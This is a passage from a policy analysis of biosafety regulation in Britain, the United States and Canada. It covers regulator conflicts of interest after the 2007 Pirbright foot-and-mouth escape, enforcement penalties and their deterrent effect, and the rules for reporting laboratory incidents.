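Defra was also the main customer of the institute it regulated. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) put its share at about 65 per cent of the institute's work at the site. *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (Callaghan, 2007) reported that Defra had committed £67 million to a £121 million rebuilding of the site and relied on the institute in emergencies involving exotic animal diseases. Defra's chief veterinary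 officer also sat on the institute's governing body, though in a personal capacity. For less dangerous pathogens, Defra's inspectors came from its own Veterinary Laboratories Agency, which handled animal pathogens itself.

In August 2007 cattle near the site caught foot-and-mouth disease from a strain that scientists did not believe was circulating in nature. The institute had been using the strain in small experiments, and Merial in a production run of 12,000 litres. Liquid waste from both went through old pipes to a shared treatment plant. Spratt thought live virus had most likely got into the pipes from Merial, leaked into the soil and reached the first farm on contractors' vehicles. He could not prove this, or even establish with confidence which organisation the virus came from. Early estimates put the cost of the outbreak above £100 million.

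Defra's inspectors had recognised that live virus might enter the pipes, so they counted them as part of the site's highest containment. Yet nobody appears to have inspected the pipes regularly and thoroughly. The institute, Merial and Defra had discussed replacing them for several years without finding the money. When Merial asked in 2004 for Defra's views on a plan to replace part of the drains, an official replied that it was "outwith my competence" to comment on the specification. Defra also had wider concerns about biosecurity at the institute, and responded by issuing licences for less than the usual five years.

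### Whether the conflict caused the escape

Spratt, who reported within a month of the outbreak, said only that Defra's roles "could be perceived as a conflict of interest". Callaghan found that there was a conflict, because Defra had a compelling interest in keeping the institute open whatever problems arose with its licence. He concluded that an independent regulator with the right expertise would at least have asked for confirmation that the drains worked, and would have considered taking action. In 2008 he went further and told the select committee that such a regulator would have taken steps to ensure that the drains worked.

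The committee concluded that the regulator's failings appeared to have contributed to the outbreak. Defra officials disagreed, according to the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Examination of Witnesses* (2008). Nick Coulson, Defra's head of international animal health, accepted that the system could improve but did not accept that it was responsible for the release, because the site's managers were in charge of biosecurity. His colleague Ruth Lysons accepted that Defra's funding of so much of the work created a potential conflict of interest.

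Coulson had a point, since Callaghan also held that managers bear the main responsibility. That does not excuse Defra, because laboratories are always responsible for their own safety and the regulator's job is to check.

A better defence is that Defra's other weaknesses could explain the failure without any conflict of interest. One senior vet, spending less than half his time on this work, covered all the laboratories with the most dangerous animal pathogens. He told Callaghan's team that inspection had been short of resources for years, and inspectors had to learn on the job. Defra spent about £30,000 a year inspecting 37 licensed laboratories in England, or roughly £800 each. HSE, the workplace safety regulator that oversaw human pathogens, had 15 specialist inspectors.

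The law was also weak. Defra's mildest sanction was withdrawing a licence, and only local councils could prosecute, which as far as Callaghan knew they had never done. Under the same law, an independent regulator in 2004 would have had to choose between closing one of the country's most important animal disease laboratories and sending it warning letters.

The letter about the drains therefore looks more like a result of ignorance than of bias. The short licences are better evidence of a conflict, although a regulator with no other sanction might have issued them anyway. The conflict probably did its damage less directly, because a department that depended on the institute's work had little reason to spend money on a tougher inspectorate and might have had to pay for new pipes if it ordered them. Callaghan explained the thin resources more mundanely, as the result of inspection being a small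 task in a large department with other goals.

Callaghan was not a neutral judge of who should take over, because he had chaired the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, until September 2007, the month the government asked him to lead the review. His six-member team recommended HSE, and it included the head of HSE's pathogen unit. But HSE was not the only interested party involved, since the team also included a Defra official and Defra supplied the secretariat. Callaghan's reasons for rejecting Defra's own agencies still seem sound. One ran laboratories, and another needed laboratories to be available during disease outbreaks, so either might have tolerated problems that a separate body would not.

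### What changed when HSE took over

On 28 April 2008, HSE became responsible for inspecting animal pathogen laboratories and enforcing the rules. The table shows how the duties in England moved.

| | Before the escape | From April 2008 | From 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues licences | Defra | Defra | HSE |
| Inspects | Defra and its Veterinary Laboratories Agency | HSE | HSE |
| Enforces the rules | Local councils | HSE | HSE |
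| Sets policy | Defra | Defra | Defra |

The new rules also gave inspectors the milder sanctions that Defra had lacked. An improvement notice orders a laboratory to fix a problem by a certain date, and a prohibition notice stops the work immediately. Laboratories can appeal against either. Inspectors could now take samples, have equipment dismantled and require people to answer questions.

Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008* (2008) estimates the cost of inspections from April to December 2008 at £110,000, which was £80,000 more than before. Officials did not try to put a value on the benefit because they could not tell how far the change would reduce the risk. But the 2007 outbreak cost over £100 million, so the extra money would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of another such escape in that period by only about one in 1,250.

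Britain therefore made the regulator more independent and changed its budget and powers at the same time. This was sensible, but nobody can say how much of any improvement came from independence. A better-funded Defra with the same power to issue notices might have done nearly as well.

Callaghan had expected Defra to keep the power to issue licences only until the end of 2008, but Defra kept it until 2015. Until then, the department that bought research from Pirbright also decided whether Pirbright could hold its viruses. This conflict of interest mattered less than before because HSE could stop dangerous work without Defra's agreement. Defra still makes policy on animal pathogens, so its interests can still influence the rules that HSE enforces.

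The move also had drawbacks. HSE lacked the veterinary expertise for its new role and had to recruit, according to the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *The HSE as a regulator*. Some witnesses doubted that HSE had enough staff to inspect often. But the extra load was modest, because HSE already regulated all but a few of the laboratories under other laws. The government also planned to recover part of the cost from the laboratories that HSE inspected. Unlike clients of private certifiers, these laboratories cannot switch to a more lenient inspector.

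It is difficult to show that British laboratories became safer as a result. Callaghan thought that joint visits by HSE and Defra in the autumn of 2007 had already raised standards, and HSE officials and laboratory representatives later told GAO that the change had strengthened oversight. But in November 2007, two months after HSE and Defra issued a safety alert, live virus from Merial again entered Pirbright's drains. Fines at Pirbright some years later suggest both that HSE was willing to punish the site and that problems continued.

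Records of escapes can't show whether the reforms worked either. Before 2007, the last outbreak that investigators had linked to Pirbright was in 1960. If such escapes happen about once in 50 years, Britain would have roughly a 70 per cent chance of going 18 years without one even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

### American agencies that inspect their own laboratories

The two parent agencies of the American select agent programme, CDC and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), both own laboratories that must register with the programme. It therefore failed the test of structural independence that GAO applied in 2017.

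The agencies had partly separated inspectors from laboratories. In 2003 CDC moved its half of the programme to an office that had no registered laboratories. APHIS also changed its reporting lines, because its half had reported to a director whose division included laboratories that the programme inspected.

CDC and APHIS also agreed to inspect each other's laboratories. APHIS was to lead inspections of CDC's laboratories from 2012, and CDC was to lead inspections of all Department of Agriculture laboratories from March 2015. But later in 2015 APHIS led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories, including one of its own. APHIS officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change to the agreement.

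The agreement is a weak safeguard even if both agencies follow it. CDC inspectors still helped inspect CDC laboratories because they knew more about human pathogens, and some APHIS inspectors said they depended on CDC colleagues to fill gaps in their knowledge. Each agency also knows that the other will inspect its laboratories in turn.

Any bias would show most clearly in penalties. Of the ten registrations the programme had suspended or revoked by 2016, only one belonged to a federal laboratory. The programme fined no federal laboratories. It referred several laboratories to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for failing to kill pathogens completely, but did not refer HHS's own laboratories over two such incidents in 2014.

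Some of this has an innocent explanation. One suspension in ten may be a fair share, depending on how many registered laboratories were federal and how well they followed the rules. The inspector general does not fine federal laboratories because the government would only be paying itself, and because he considers other measures, such as corrective plans, more effective. Britain's HSE cannot fine or prosecute other Crown bodies, even though it is independent. The 2014 incidents are harder to excuse, but GAO found that the programme was inconsistent about referrals in general, so carelessness is as plausible as favouritism.

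For security reasons, the programme does not disclose which laboratories are registered or the details of their violations, so outsiders cannot compare how it treats CDC and university laboratories. This secrecy may well be justified, but it makes the regulator's independence more important because the public cannot check its decisions.

Five of GAO's 11 recommendations concerned independence, and GAO has recorded the agencies' responses. APHIS put in writing that its programme director reports directly to the office of the agency's head. CDC and APHIS officials now meet every two weeks to schedule inspections and confirm who will lead them. An outside review completed in March 2019 made eight more recommendations. A senior official told GAO that an independent board would regularly assess the risks of the programme's structure.

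One safeguard has narrowed, since CDC now leads inspections only of APHIS's own laboratories, not of all Department of Agriculture laboratories. Overall, these steps make it harder for a conflict of interest to influence an inspection unnoticed. But the programme stayed inside the two agencies, so it had not met GAO's original test when GAO closed its recommendations.

### Canada's regulator and the Winnipeg laboratory

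Canada has a broader licensing law than the United States, but its regulator has the same conflict of interest. The Public Health Agency of Canada licenses laboratories and also runs the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which handles some of the most dangerous human pathogens. The arrangement drew more attention after 2019, when the agency removed two scientists from the Winnipeg laboratory over security concerns.

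Canadian officials told GAO that they were aware of the conflict of interest and tried to hold laboratories under the Health Minister to the same rules as other laboratories. They may have done so, but this safeguard depends on the good faith of the people who have the conflict.

Canada's procedures for suspending a licence are also designed for cases where the licence holder and the regulator are separate. If the agency wanted to suspend Winnipeg's licence and the laboratory objected, the Minister and the laboratory, which answers to the same Minister, would each choose a member of the review panel. A senior official would probably settle the matter long before that, and there might be no formal record of the kind that a dispute with a university produces.

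Switzerland solved a similar overlap simply, by permanently transferring inspection of the one laboratory in the regulator's own hierarchy to another jurisdiction. Canada could do the same for its Winnipeg laboratory and leave the rest of its system alone, although it might struggle to find other inspectors who know level 4 laboratories.

### The case for keeping regulators close to science

Defenders of the American arrangement argue that inspectors need scientists nearby. Select agent inspectors can ask experts elsewhere in CDC or APHIS about unfamiliar techniques or equipment, and CDC scientists have helped write the programme's guidance. Programme officials also told GAO that the parent agencies provide extra money and administrative support when needed. APHIS, for example, used a contingency fund to hire more staff.

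Officials also said that the programme responded quickly when the anthrax shipments came to light in 2015 partly because CDC's half of it belonged to an office that prepared for emergencies. A separate agency would have to build its own emergency staff from scratch.

Expertise is the strongest of these arguments, but a regulator can get scientific advice without sharing a parent body with the laboratories. HSE takes difficult scientific questions to outside advisory committees, and French and German regulators have similar committees. Programme officials limited how often they consulted CDC and APHIS scientists because they worried about appearing to have a conflict of interest.

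A regulator's closeness to laboratories can also leave it short of money. American inspectors told GAO that they had to compete for training funds with their agencies' own scientists, who got priority if they were presenting research at a conference. Inspectors rarely present research, so they seldom attended. Similarly, Defra put its larger goals ahead of inspection. A separate regulator also competes for money, but with other public services rather than with the laboratories it inspects.

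Some people go further and argue that a regulator should share the risk when a laboratory's work is of national importance. Callaghan wanted regulators and laboratories to talk constructively, but he rejected this idea because he thought a regulator that accepted part of the risk would lose its independence. This seems right, because anyone who has accepted a risk will find it harder to condemn later.

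### The American review body of 2026

The third-party review body in the July 2026 policy is nominally independent, but the funding agencies are responsible for setting it up. It could easily pass GAO's test as a check on universities and their scientists, provided that members don't review projects from their own institutions. It looks much weaker as a check on the funding agencies.

The second role matters more, because universities already face other reviews. A panel is most useful when the agency favors a project that should be stopped, but the panel can then only make a recommendation to the agency that created it.

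The new panel could still improve on the 2017 review group, which was part of HHS. It must publish a yearly report, so an agency that overrules it may have to defend its decision in public. The pressure this creates depends on how much detail the report gives.

The panel's independence will depend largely on who can appoint and dismiss its members, who pays for its staff, and whether an agency must give reasons for rejecting its advice. None of this will be known until the panel appears. A panel created by the funding agencies could still be fairly independent if its members served fixed terms and its advice was published case by case, but not if the agencies could quietly replace members who said no too often.

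### Proposals for a separate American agency

Some American biosafety specialists want Congress to go further and create a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. It would take over the select agent programme from CDC and APHIS, along with oversight of research that others could misuse. It would also have authority over private companies, so a company that studies West Nile virus with its investors' money would gain a federal regulator.

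The plan addresses two of the conflicts. The agency would have its own budget, separate from any body that funds life sciences research, and would neither conduct nor fund high-risk biological research. It would sponsor studies of laboratory safety, but with less hazardous substitutes for dangerous pathogens. It would also keep a national register of level 3 and 4 laboratories, investigate accidents and run a hotline for whistleblowers.

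The fourth conflict, sponsorship, could come back in another form. Supporters also expect the agency to help the biotechnology industry by simplifying the rules, and to protect America's competitive position. Clear rules are good for everyone, but a regulator that has to show Congress how much it has helped an industry begins to act as its sponsor. The Atomic Energy Commission is a warning of this risk. Congress could avoid the problem by giving the agency only a safety mission and leaving other departments to promote biotechnology.

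The proposed agency's size is another concern, because it would also regulate laboratory animals, the shipping of infectious material and imports of biological samples. Combining these would give laboratories a single point of contact, which British laboratories appreciated after 2015. But each transfer of responsibility needs new law, money and staff, and the select agent programme could lose experienced inspectors in the process. Supporters concede that the politics would be difficult, but warn that Congress may pass a less carefully designed law if it waits for a serious accident.

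A narrower proposal, a Senate bill called the Risky Research Review Act, would create an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. Other agencies could not fund high-risk life sciences research without the board's approval. This would fix the main weakness of the 2026 panel, because the funder would no longer make the final decision. However, the board would not review privately funded research, and CDC and APHIS would still inspect their own laboratories.

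Congress could fix that last problem separately by moving the select agent programme out of CDC and APHIS. The programme already has its own inspectors, rules and records, so moving it would be easier than building a new agency. Britain's experience suggests moving everything at once. Its government separated inspection from Defra within nine months of the escape, but took seven more years to move the licences.

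## Inspection, penalties and other enforcement

A regulator with no conflict of interest still has to find violations and act on them. Before 2008, Defra had almost no options between sending a warning letter and revoking a licence. Regulators in Britain, Canada and the United States now have a wider range of measures, but they seldom use the more severe ones.

### From advice to prosecution

Enforcement in all three countries starts with advice and a list of corrections. Different officials control the tougher measures, as the table shows. The American column covers the select agent programme, except in the last row.

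| Measure | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and required corrections | CDC and APHIS inspectors | HSE inspectors | Public Health Agency inspectors |
| Formal notice or order | CDC or APHIS | HSE | Public Health Agency |
| Stopping the work | CDC or APHIS | HSE | Minister of Health, or an inspector's order |
| Civil penalty | Health department's inspector general, or APHIS | None | Enacted in 2026, not in force by May |
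| Prosecution | Federal prosecutors, after an FBI investigation | HSE in England and Wales, public prosecutors in Scotland | Public prosecutors, on the agency's recommendation |
| Loss of research money | Funding agencies | Funders, under their own terms | Funders, under their own terms |

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sorts violations into low, moderate and serious. Copying errors in an inventory are low, a centrifuge without proper safety cups is moderate, and keeping a select agent in an unregistered room is serious. The program can treat a low violation more severely if the laboratory repeats it.

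The laboratory normally has 30 days from the inspection report to fix any violations. If it has many violations or keeps repeating them, the programme can offer it a corrective action plan with deadlines and progress reports. In more dangerous cases, such as when exhaust filters have failed a test, the programme can order "immediate action", which may close one room or stop one scientist's work. A full suspension stops all select agent work at the organisation, although the organisation may keep its agents in secure storage. The programme revokes a registration only if the organisation cannot or will not comply and is therefore a threat.

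The inspectors cannot fine anyone themselves. CDC's inspectors recommend civil penalties to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the agriculture inspectors recommend them to an enforcement office within APHIS. Either group can refer a suspected crime to the FBI.

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act gives inspectors the unusually flexible power to order a laboratory to take any measure they consider necessary to correct or prevent a violation. The order applies immediately, even while the Minister reviews it. If the laboratory refuses, inspectors can have the work done and charge the laboratory for it. Such an order is much quicker than an ordinary suspension, which a laboratory can contest for months.

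The Government of Canada's *Compliance Activities and Enforcement Continuum* lists the other Canadian measures, which range from requests for correction through notices of non-compliance to the loss of a licence and a recommendation to prosecute. The maximum penalty for most offences involving risk group 2 pathogens is a fine of 250,000 Canadian dollars and six months in prison. For more dangerous agents it is a million dollars and five years, and recklessness or deliberate release can bring longer sentences. Each day of a continuing offence counts as a separate offence.

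A court can impose these penalties only if a prosecutor takes the case and proves it to a criminal standard, which is a lot of effort for a minor breach such as forgetting to report a change of safety officer. Parliament therefore added civil penalties in March 2026, of up to $50,000 for an individual and $250,000 for an organisation. They will mostly apply to failures to notify the agency or give it information, and the Minister will be able to publish the offender's name. The civil penalties had not come into force by late May.

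In Britain, HSE can prosecute when its notices are ignored. For example, a Cornish sawmill ignored three improvement notices, and in August 2026 a court fined it £20,000, fined its managing director £5,000 and banned him from running a company for five years, according to HSE's *Cornwall sawmill and company director fined* (2026). HSE can use the same powers against a laboratory and its directors.

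### American inspections and settlements

The Federal Select Agent Program conducted 196 inspections in 2024. CDC did 119, APHIS did 24, and the two agencies did 53 together. That is almost one inspection for each of the 230 registered organisations, though some were probably inspected more than once and others not at all.

Few of these visits led to anything beyond a list of corrections. Two organisations were on corrective action plans during the year, including one placed on a plan that year. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one organisation to the APHIS enforcement office and none to the health department's inspector general, and it shared 14 security matters with the FBI.

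The Federal Select Agent Program aims to send each inspection report within 30 business days, because a laboratory needs the report before it can formally correct its violations. It says it sent 164 final reports in 2025, 88 per cent of them on time, and took 19 business days on average. Nearly all the late ones followed a 43-day lapse in government funding that autumn. The programme had met its target for every report in the three previous years. It also issued two immediate action findings in 2025, both within eight business days.

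The number of reports differs from the number of inspections because seven of the 164 reports covered visits from 2024, and 12 visits from December 2025 had no report by the end of the year. This suggests about 169 inspections in 2025, somewhat fewer than the year before.

Fines are rare and come through settlements. The law allows up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustments for inflation. In the largest of three published settlements, a Texas university agreed to pay $1 million in 2008. *Select Agents and Toxins*, an archived list kept by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives 13 allegations against the university, including aerosol experiments without the necessary approval, staff handling select agents without clearance, and a failure to report exposures. At $500,000 each, these could have led to $6.5 million in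 fines, or more, because some covered several violations.

The other two settlements concerned access to select agents. A Utah laboratory paid $250,000 in 2017 for letting in someone who had no FBI clearance and turned out to be legally barred from access (HHS OIG, *Utah Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations*, 2017). A Wisconsin laboratory agreed to pay $30,000 for letting in two people without current clearance (HHS OIG, *Wisconsin Laboratory Agrees to Pay $30,000*, 2022). The difference seems reasonable if the Wisconsin staff had merely let their clearances lapse, but the published notice is too short to show whether they had.

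Settlements let both sides avoid a hearing, but they limit what outsiders can learn. According to the inspector general's archive, every settling party contested the allegations and denied liability, so nobody has had to establish publicly what happened. The notices for Utah and Wisconsin do not name the laboratories, so a neighbour or prospective employee could not use them to find out which laboratory was involved.

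### British fines and Crown immunity

British penalties are smaller but easier for the public to follow, because HSE names the offender. Its most useful recent case concerns a diagnostics laboratory on an industrial estate in Axminster, Devon, close to a gym and a bakery. HSE's *Fine for companies following failures at high-containment facility* describes how two successive operators worked with dangerous organisms, including the bacterium that causes typhoid, without giving HSE the legally required advance notice. Neither had properly maintained or tested key safety equipment. The laboratory was in such poor condition that staff could not disinfect it effectively, although nothing escaped and nobody fell ill.

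The first operator, Omega Diagnostics, stopped work once it realised it had not notified HSE. In May 2025 magistrates fined it £35,000 and ordered it to pay £26,887 in costs. The second, Lab 21 Healthcare, knew about the requirement but carried on for about seven months before telling HSE and stopping. HSE's inspector said its motives were commercial and included avoiding regulatory scrutiny. In September 2025 the Crown Court fined it £52,000, plus £26,000 in costs. Three of its directors denied related charges, and the court set their trial for September 2026.

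Reporting a breach does not protect a laboratory from prosecution. The Pirbright Institute reported breaches of its animal pathogen licence as soon as it learned of them and stopped all similar work, but was still fined £22,000. No virus escaped in the incidents. Prosecuting a laboratory that reported its own breaches shows that HSE takes the rules seriously, but it may make other laboratories hesitate to report theirs.

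HSE cannot prosecute government bodies, because the Crown is immune. It can instead issue a Crown censure, a formal record that the evidence would have given a realistic prospect of conviction if the law had allowed a trial. SHP Online, a workplace safety trade publication, reports that HSE censured the Animal Health and Veterinary Laboratories Agency, which was part of Defra. The agency had absorbed the body that used to supply Defra's inspectors. Between 2009 and 2011, the agency's Exeter laboratory sent samples of the bacterium that causes bovine tuberculosis to another site without reliably killing the bacteria first. Some staff had raised concerns, but managers had done nothing.

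A censure costs the agency no money and gives no individual a criminal record, but it puts the failings on record, and the agency's chief executive had to attend in person to accept them. The agency also rewrote its procedures and retrained its staff. As with American federal laboratories, a fine would only have moved public money around, so a censure probably deters the agency itself almost as well. But if the agency offends again, HSE has no stronger measure except stopping the work.

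Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act binds the federal and provincial governments, so the national laboratory in Winnipeg has the same legal duties as a university. But the laboratory and its regulator are part of the same agency, so a prosecution seems very unlikely.

### Whether breaking the rules paid

A simple model of deterrence compares two sums. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it saves more by doing so than it expects to lose, and the expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The Axminster case supplies the penalty, because Lab 21 had to pay £78,000 in fine and costs together. HSE has not published an estimate of what the company saved, so the figures below are assumptions:

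- To comply, the company would have had to stop work for a month to notify HSE and repair the laboratory.
- During that month it would have paid five idle staff, at £4,000 each including overheads, which comes to £20,000.
- Repairs and overdue maintenance would have cost £25,000.
- Getting caught has no cost beyond the £78,000.

On these assumptions the company saved £45,000 by breaking the rules. Breaking them was profitable if the chance of getting caught was below 45/78, or about 58 per cent, because the expected penalty was then less than the saving.

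| Chance of getting caught | Expected cost of a £78,000 penalty | Penalty needed to cancel a £45,000 saving |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £78,000 | £45,000 |
| 50% | £39,000 | £90,000 |
| 20% | £15,600 | £225,000 |
| 5% | £3,900 | £900,000 |

If getting caught also forces the company to pay for the repairs, the break-even chance falls to about 44 per cent. If the company would have saved only half as much, it falls to 29 per cent. Delay raises the break-even chance because it reduces the real value of the fine. The court sentenced Lab 21 more than six years after HSE's inspection in April 2019, and at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, £78,000 paid that much later was worth only about £57,000 at the time of the inspection.

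The chance of getting caught was probably well below any of these break-even points. HSE learned of the work because the company eventually reported it. A routine inspection would probably not have found the laboratory, because HSE had no notice that it was doing this work. Two of the criteria HSE (2012) gave for choosing which level 3 laboratories to inspect were the inherent hazard and the time since the last inspection, and neither would lead inspectors to a laboratory HSE did not know about. An unhappy employee or an accident could still have exposed the company.

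Comparing the two operators leads to a similar conclusion without having to guess at savings. Omega, which stopped when it discovered its mistake, paid about £62,000 in total. Lab 21, which knowingly carried on for seven months, paid about £16,000 more, or roughly £2,300 for each extra month. Courts also consider a company's size and other circumstances, so the gap may not be purely a penalty for dishonesty, but it is small. Part of the reason is that Lab 21 got full credit for an early guilty plea (White, 2025, *Novacyt subsidiary fined for HSE breach at 'historical operation'*). Full credit normally cuts a fine by a third, so without it the fine would have been 50% larger.

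The model leaves out several consequences that may matter more than the fine. Lab 21 paid its own lawyers, and its parent company, Novacyt, had to tell investors about the conviction. The directors faced personal charges, and the threat of a criminal record may weigh more on them than any fine on the company. Personal liability is particularly important here because Lab 21 had stopped trading by the time the court sentenced it (*Novacyt subsidiary fined £52,000 over health and safety breaches*, 2025). The fine couldn't change how the company behaved, although it could still warn others.

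Fines would have to rise a great deal to make up for a low chance of detection, and courts are unlikely to fine a small company £900,000 for an offence that harmed nobody. Improving detection looks more practical. Canada's rule that suppliers check the recipient's licence improves detection cheaply, although it would not catch a diagnostic laboratory that grows its pathogens from patients' samples.

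### Why stopping work can hurt more than a fine

A laboratory with 20 staff at the same £4,000 a month each would spend £80,000 in wages and overheads for every month of suspension, while those staff could not do their main work. That is slightly more than Lab 21's entire bill. The laboratory may also miss deadlines for grants and contracts, and experiments that depend on live animals may have to start again. Scientists whose careers depend on publishing may leave for a laboratory that is open.

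A suspension also works on government laboratories, where fines achieve little. In July 2019 CDC ordered the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to stop its work with select agents. One problem was the treatment of waste water from its high-containment laboratories. A flood in 2018 had damaged the steam plant that sterilised the water, and the institute had switched to a chemical method. Inspectors also found that staff had not consistently followed safety procedures. The institute got permission to resume some work that November and the rest in the spring of 2020.

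The order shows that the select agent programme will close a large and important federal laboratory, which is evidence against the suspicion that it is lenient with the government. It is weaker evidence of how the programme would treat its own parent agencies, since the institute belongs to neither. Citing national security, CDC declined to publish details of its reasons, so the public learned that something had gone wrong but not how dangerous it was.

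Suspending a laboratory also harms people outside it. A suspension at the Fort Detrick institute can interrupt work on treatments for diseases such as Ebola, and closing a hospital laboratory leaves patients waiting for results. These harms can make a regulator hesitate, as Defra may have done over Pirbright.

Canada's rules make suspension a harder choice still. By default, a laboratory must destroy its pathogens or transfer them to a licensed facility within five days of a suspension taking effect. An American laboratory can lock up its collection and resume work when the suspension ends, but a Canadian one could lose strains that took decades to collect over a problem it might fix in a month. The Minister can prevent this by specifying other measures, and probably would in most cases.

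Partial measures avoid much of the damage. An order that closes one room or stops one scientist disrupts the laboratory enough to get its attention but lets everyone else keep working. British prohibition notices and Canadian inspectors' orders can work the same way. The July 2026 policy's bar on federal life sciences funding could cost American universities far more than any of these measures, but it is too recent for anyone to know how agencies will use it.

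### Compliance or leniency

Canada's record has even fewer penalties than the American one. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Centre for Biosecurity Annual Report 2018-2019* (2020) reports inspections of 78 licences in a year, which found 468 shortcomings against the biosafety standard, or six per licence, and eight breaches of the Act or regulations. The agency issued 39 notices of non-compliance and two orders. No licence suspension or prosecution under the Act appears to have become public.

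One explanation is that laboratories mostly comply. The Public Health Agency of Canada's audit office takes this view in its *Evaluation of the Biosecurity Program 2019-2020 to 2024-2025* (2026), which reports that 99 per cent of compliance issues were minor. Laboratories also seem to fix what inspectors find. The share of issues they dealt with on time rose from 82 per cent in 2017 to 98 per cent in 2019–20. If a notice is enough to get a problem fixed, a fine adds cost and ill will without improving safety.

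The other explanation is that regulators are lenient. The agency that inspects the laboratories also decides which violations are minor, and it has an interest in reporting success. A regulator may also avoid penalties because they take years, as in Axminster, or because it depends on laboratories to be open with it.

A low number of penalties is consistent with both explanations, so its value as evidence depends on how much the regulator sees. The American programme visits its registered laboratories often, so a low number there is fair evidence that most of them have no glaring faults. Canada's agency inspects every licence for risk group 4 work once a year and those for risk group 3 once every three years. But according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act and Regulations Framework* (2022), it could inspect only 6 per cent of risk group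 2 licences a year. At that rate it would need more than 16 years to reach them all, and the evaluation notes that these laboratories report a disproportionate share of exposures. The absence of penalties in that group is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

Video could raise the number of inspections. The agency used video inspections during the pandemic, and the 2026 amendments confirm that inspectors may enter a laboratory remotely with the knowledge of the person in charge. But the laboratory chooses what the camera shows. The 2022 evaluation also found that video inspections took a lot of staff time for both the agency and the laboratories, and most of the federal officials consulted for it thought they could not fully replace in-person visits.

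British enforcement figures are of little help in judging the oversight of laboratories because HSE's totals cover every kind of workplace it regulates. Recent separate counts for laboratories are hard to find. HSE carried out 14,700 inspections in 2023/24, down from 16,800 the year before, according to *HSE Annual Statistics and Update on HSE Business Plan*, a summary by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. DAC Beachcroft also reports that HSE completed 246 prosecutions in 2024/25, with a conviction rate of 96 per cent and more than £33 million in fines. The fines average about £140,000 per conviction, far more than either Axminster company paid, though large firms pull the average up. In 2012 HSE had 11 specialist inspectors for biological agents, down from 15 around the time of the Pirbright escape.

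Checks that the regulator does not control would provide better evidence. An outside team could reinspect a random sample of laboratories soon after the official visit and compare the findings, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. If the team found many serious problems that the official inspectors had missed or called minor, leniency would be the better explanation. A lack of skill could produce the same result, so the team would also need to ask the inspectors what they had noticed and why they had left it out.

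Canada already inspects some risk group 2 laboratories chosen at random and others chosen because they look risky. The random inspections show how well ordinary laboratories comply. If Canada published their results separately, outsiders could judge the claim that 99 per cent of problems are minor.

A regulator is being lenient if it finds the same serious fault in a laboratory at two inspections in a row and responds with the same letter. The American severity list makes this easier to check in principle, because it gives examples of violations that call for each response. But only insiders or auditors can make the comparison, because the programme keeps each laboratory's violations confidential.

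A final test of inspection is whether inspectors find most serious violations. In the best-known cases, they did not. A laboratory regulated by the select agent programme shipped live anthrax for 12 years, Lab 21 and Pirbright reported their own violations, and staff at the Exeter laboratory had already told their managers about the problem. These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, since a fault that an inspector catches early seldom makes the news. Still, they suggest that inspectors are better at finding broken equipment and missing records than work that a laboratory hides or does not know it is doing wrong.

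## Reporting laboratory incidents and publishing the reports

Inspectors spend a few days a year in a laboratory, so they miss many of the spills and broken tubes that staff see. Requiring laboratories to report these incidents is meant to inform the regulator. Publishing the reports can help other laboratories avoid the same accidents and let neighbours know that they happened.

### What a reporting rule has to settle

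Every reporting rule needs to specify which incidents must be reported, by when, and to whom. A good rule also covers who investigates the cause, what is made public, and what happens to people who report their own mistakes. The table compares five sets of rules.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Exposure to an agent in risk group 2 or above; also losses, releases and unlicensed possession | Without delay | Yearly analysis that names no laboratory |
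| US select agent programme | Theft, loss or release of a listed agent | Immediately | Yearly totals |
| NIH guidelines now | Significant accidents, illnesses and violations in genetic engineering research | Immediately for the more serious exposures, otherwise 30 days | Reports, to those who request them |
| NIH draft of August 2026 | Infections, releases that could affect the community, incidents at level 3 or 4, level 2 exposures that need specific treatment, violations | 24 hours, with a full report within 30 days | Every report, on the institution's website |
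| Britain | Escape or near escape of an agent likely to cause severe illness; infections caught at work | Without delay | No yearly analysis like Canada's |

If a technician working with ordinary *Salmonella* pricks a finger on a contaminated needle, a Canadian laboratory must report it. In the United States, the accident would not be reportable to the select agent programme, because *Salmonella* is not a listed agent, and NIH's current guidelines would not apply, because the bacteria are not genetically modified. Under the draft, a university with NIH funding would have to notify NIH if the technician needed antibiotics. If first aid was enough, the university's biosafety committee would handle it. In Britain, the employer would have to tell HSE if the technician caught the infection, but the needle prick alone would probably not meet the severe-illness threshold for reporting.

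Canada and the NIH draft both split reporting into two stages. The laboratory notifies officials early, while treatment can still help, and submits a report later, after it has had time to work out what went wrong.

### How Canada's system works

Canada has the most complete public record of laboratory incidents. The Public Health Agency launched its surveillance system, Laboratory Incident Notification Canada, in December 2015. A licensed laboratory reports an incident on a standard online form, which it cannot submit until it completes the mandatory fields. Agency staff check the report and review the laboratory's containment. The laboratory must then send a follow-up report on the causes and what it has done about them.

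In 2024 the agency received 185 reports. Of these, 102 were about possible exposures, 67 were about incidents that exposed nobody, and 16 were other kinds of notice. In earlier years, the most common incident without an exposure was a laboratory finding that it held or had grown a pathogen its licence did not cover. The agency ruled out 31 of the possible exposures, for example because nobody had been at risk or because the agent was in risk group 1. The other 71 were confirmed exposure incidents, which affected 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common skin bacterium, and two others had suspected infections.

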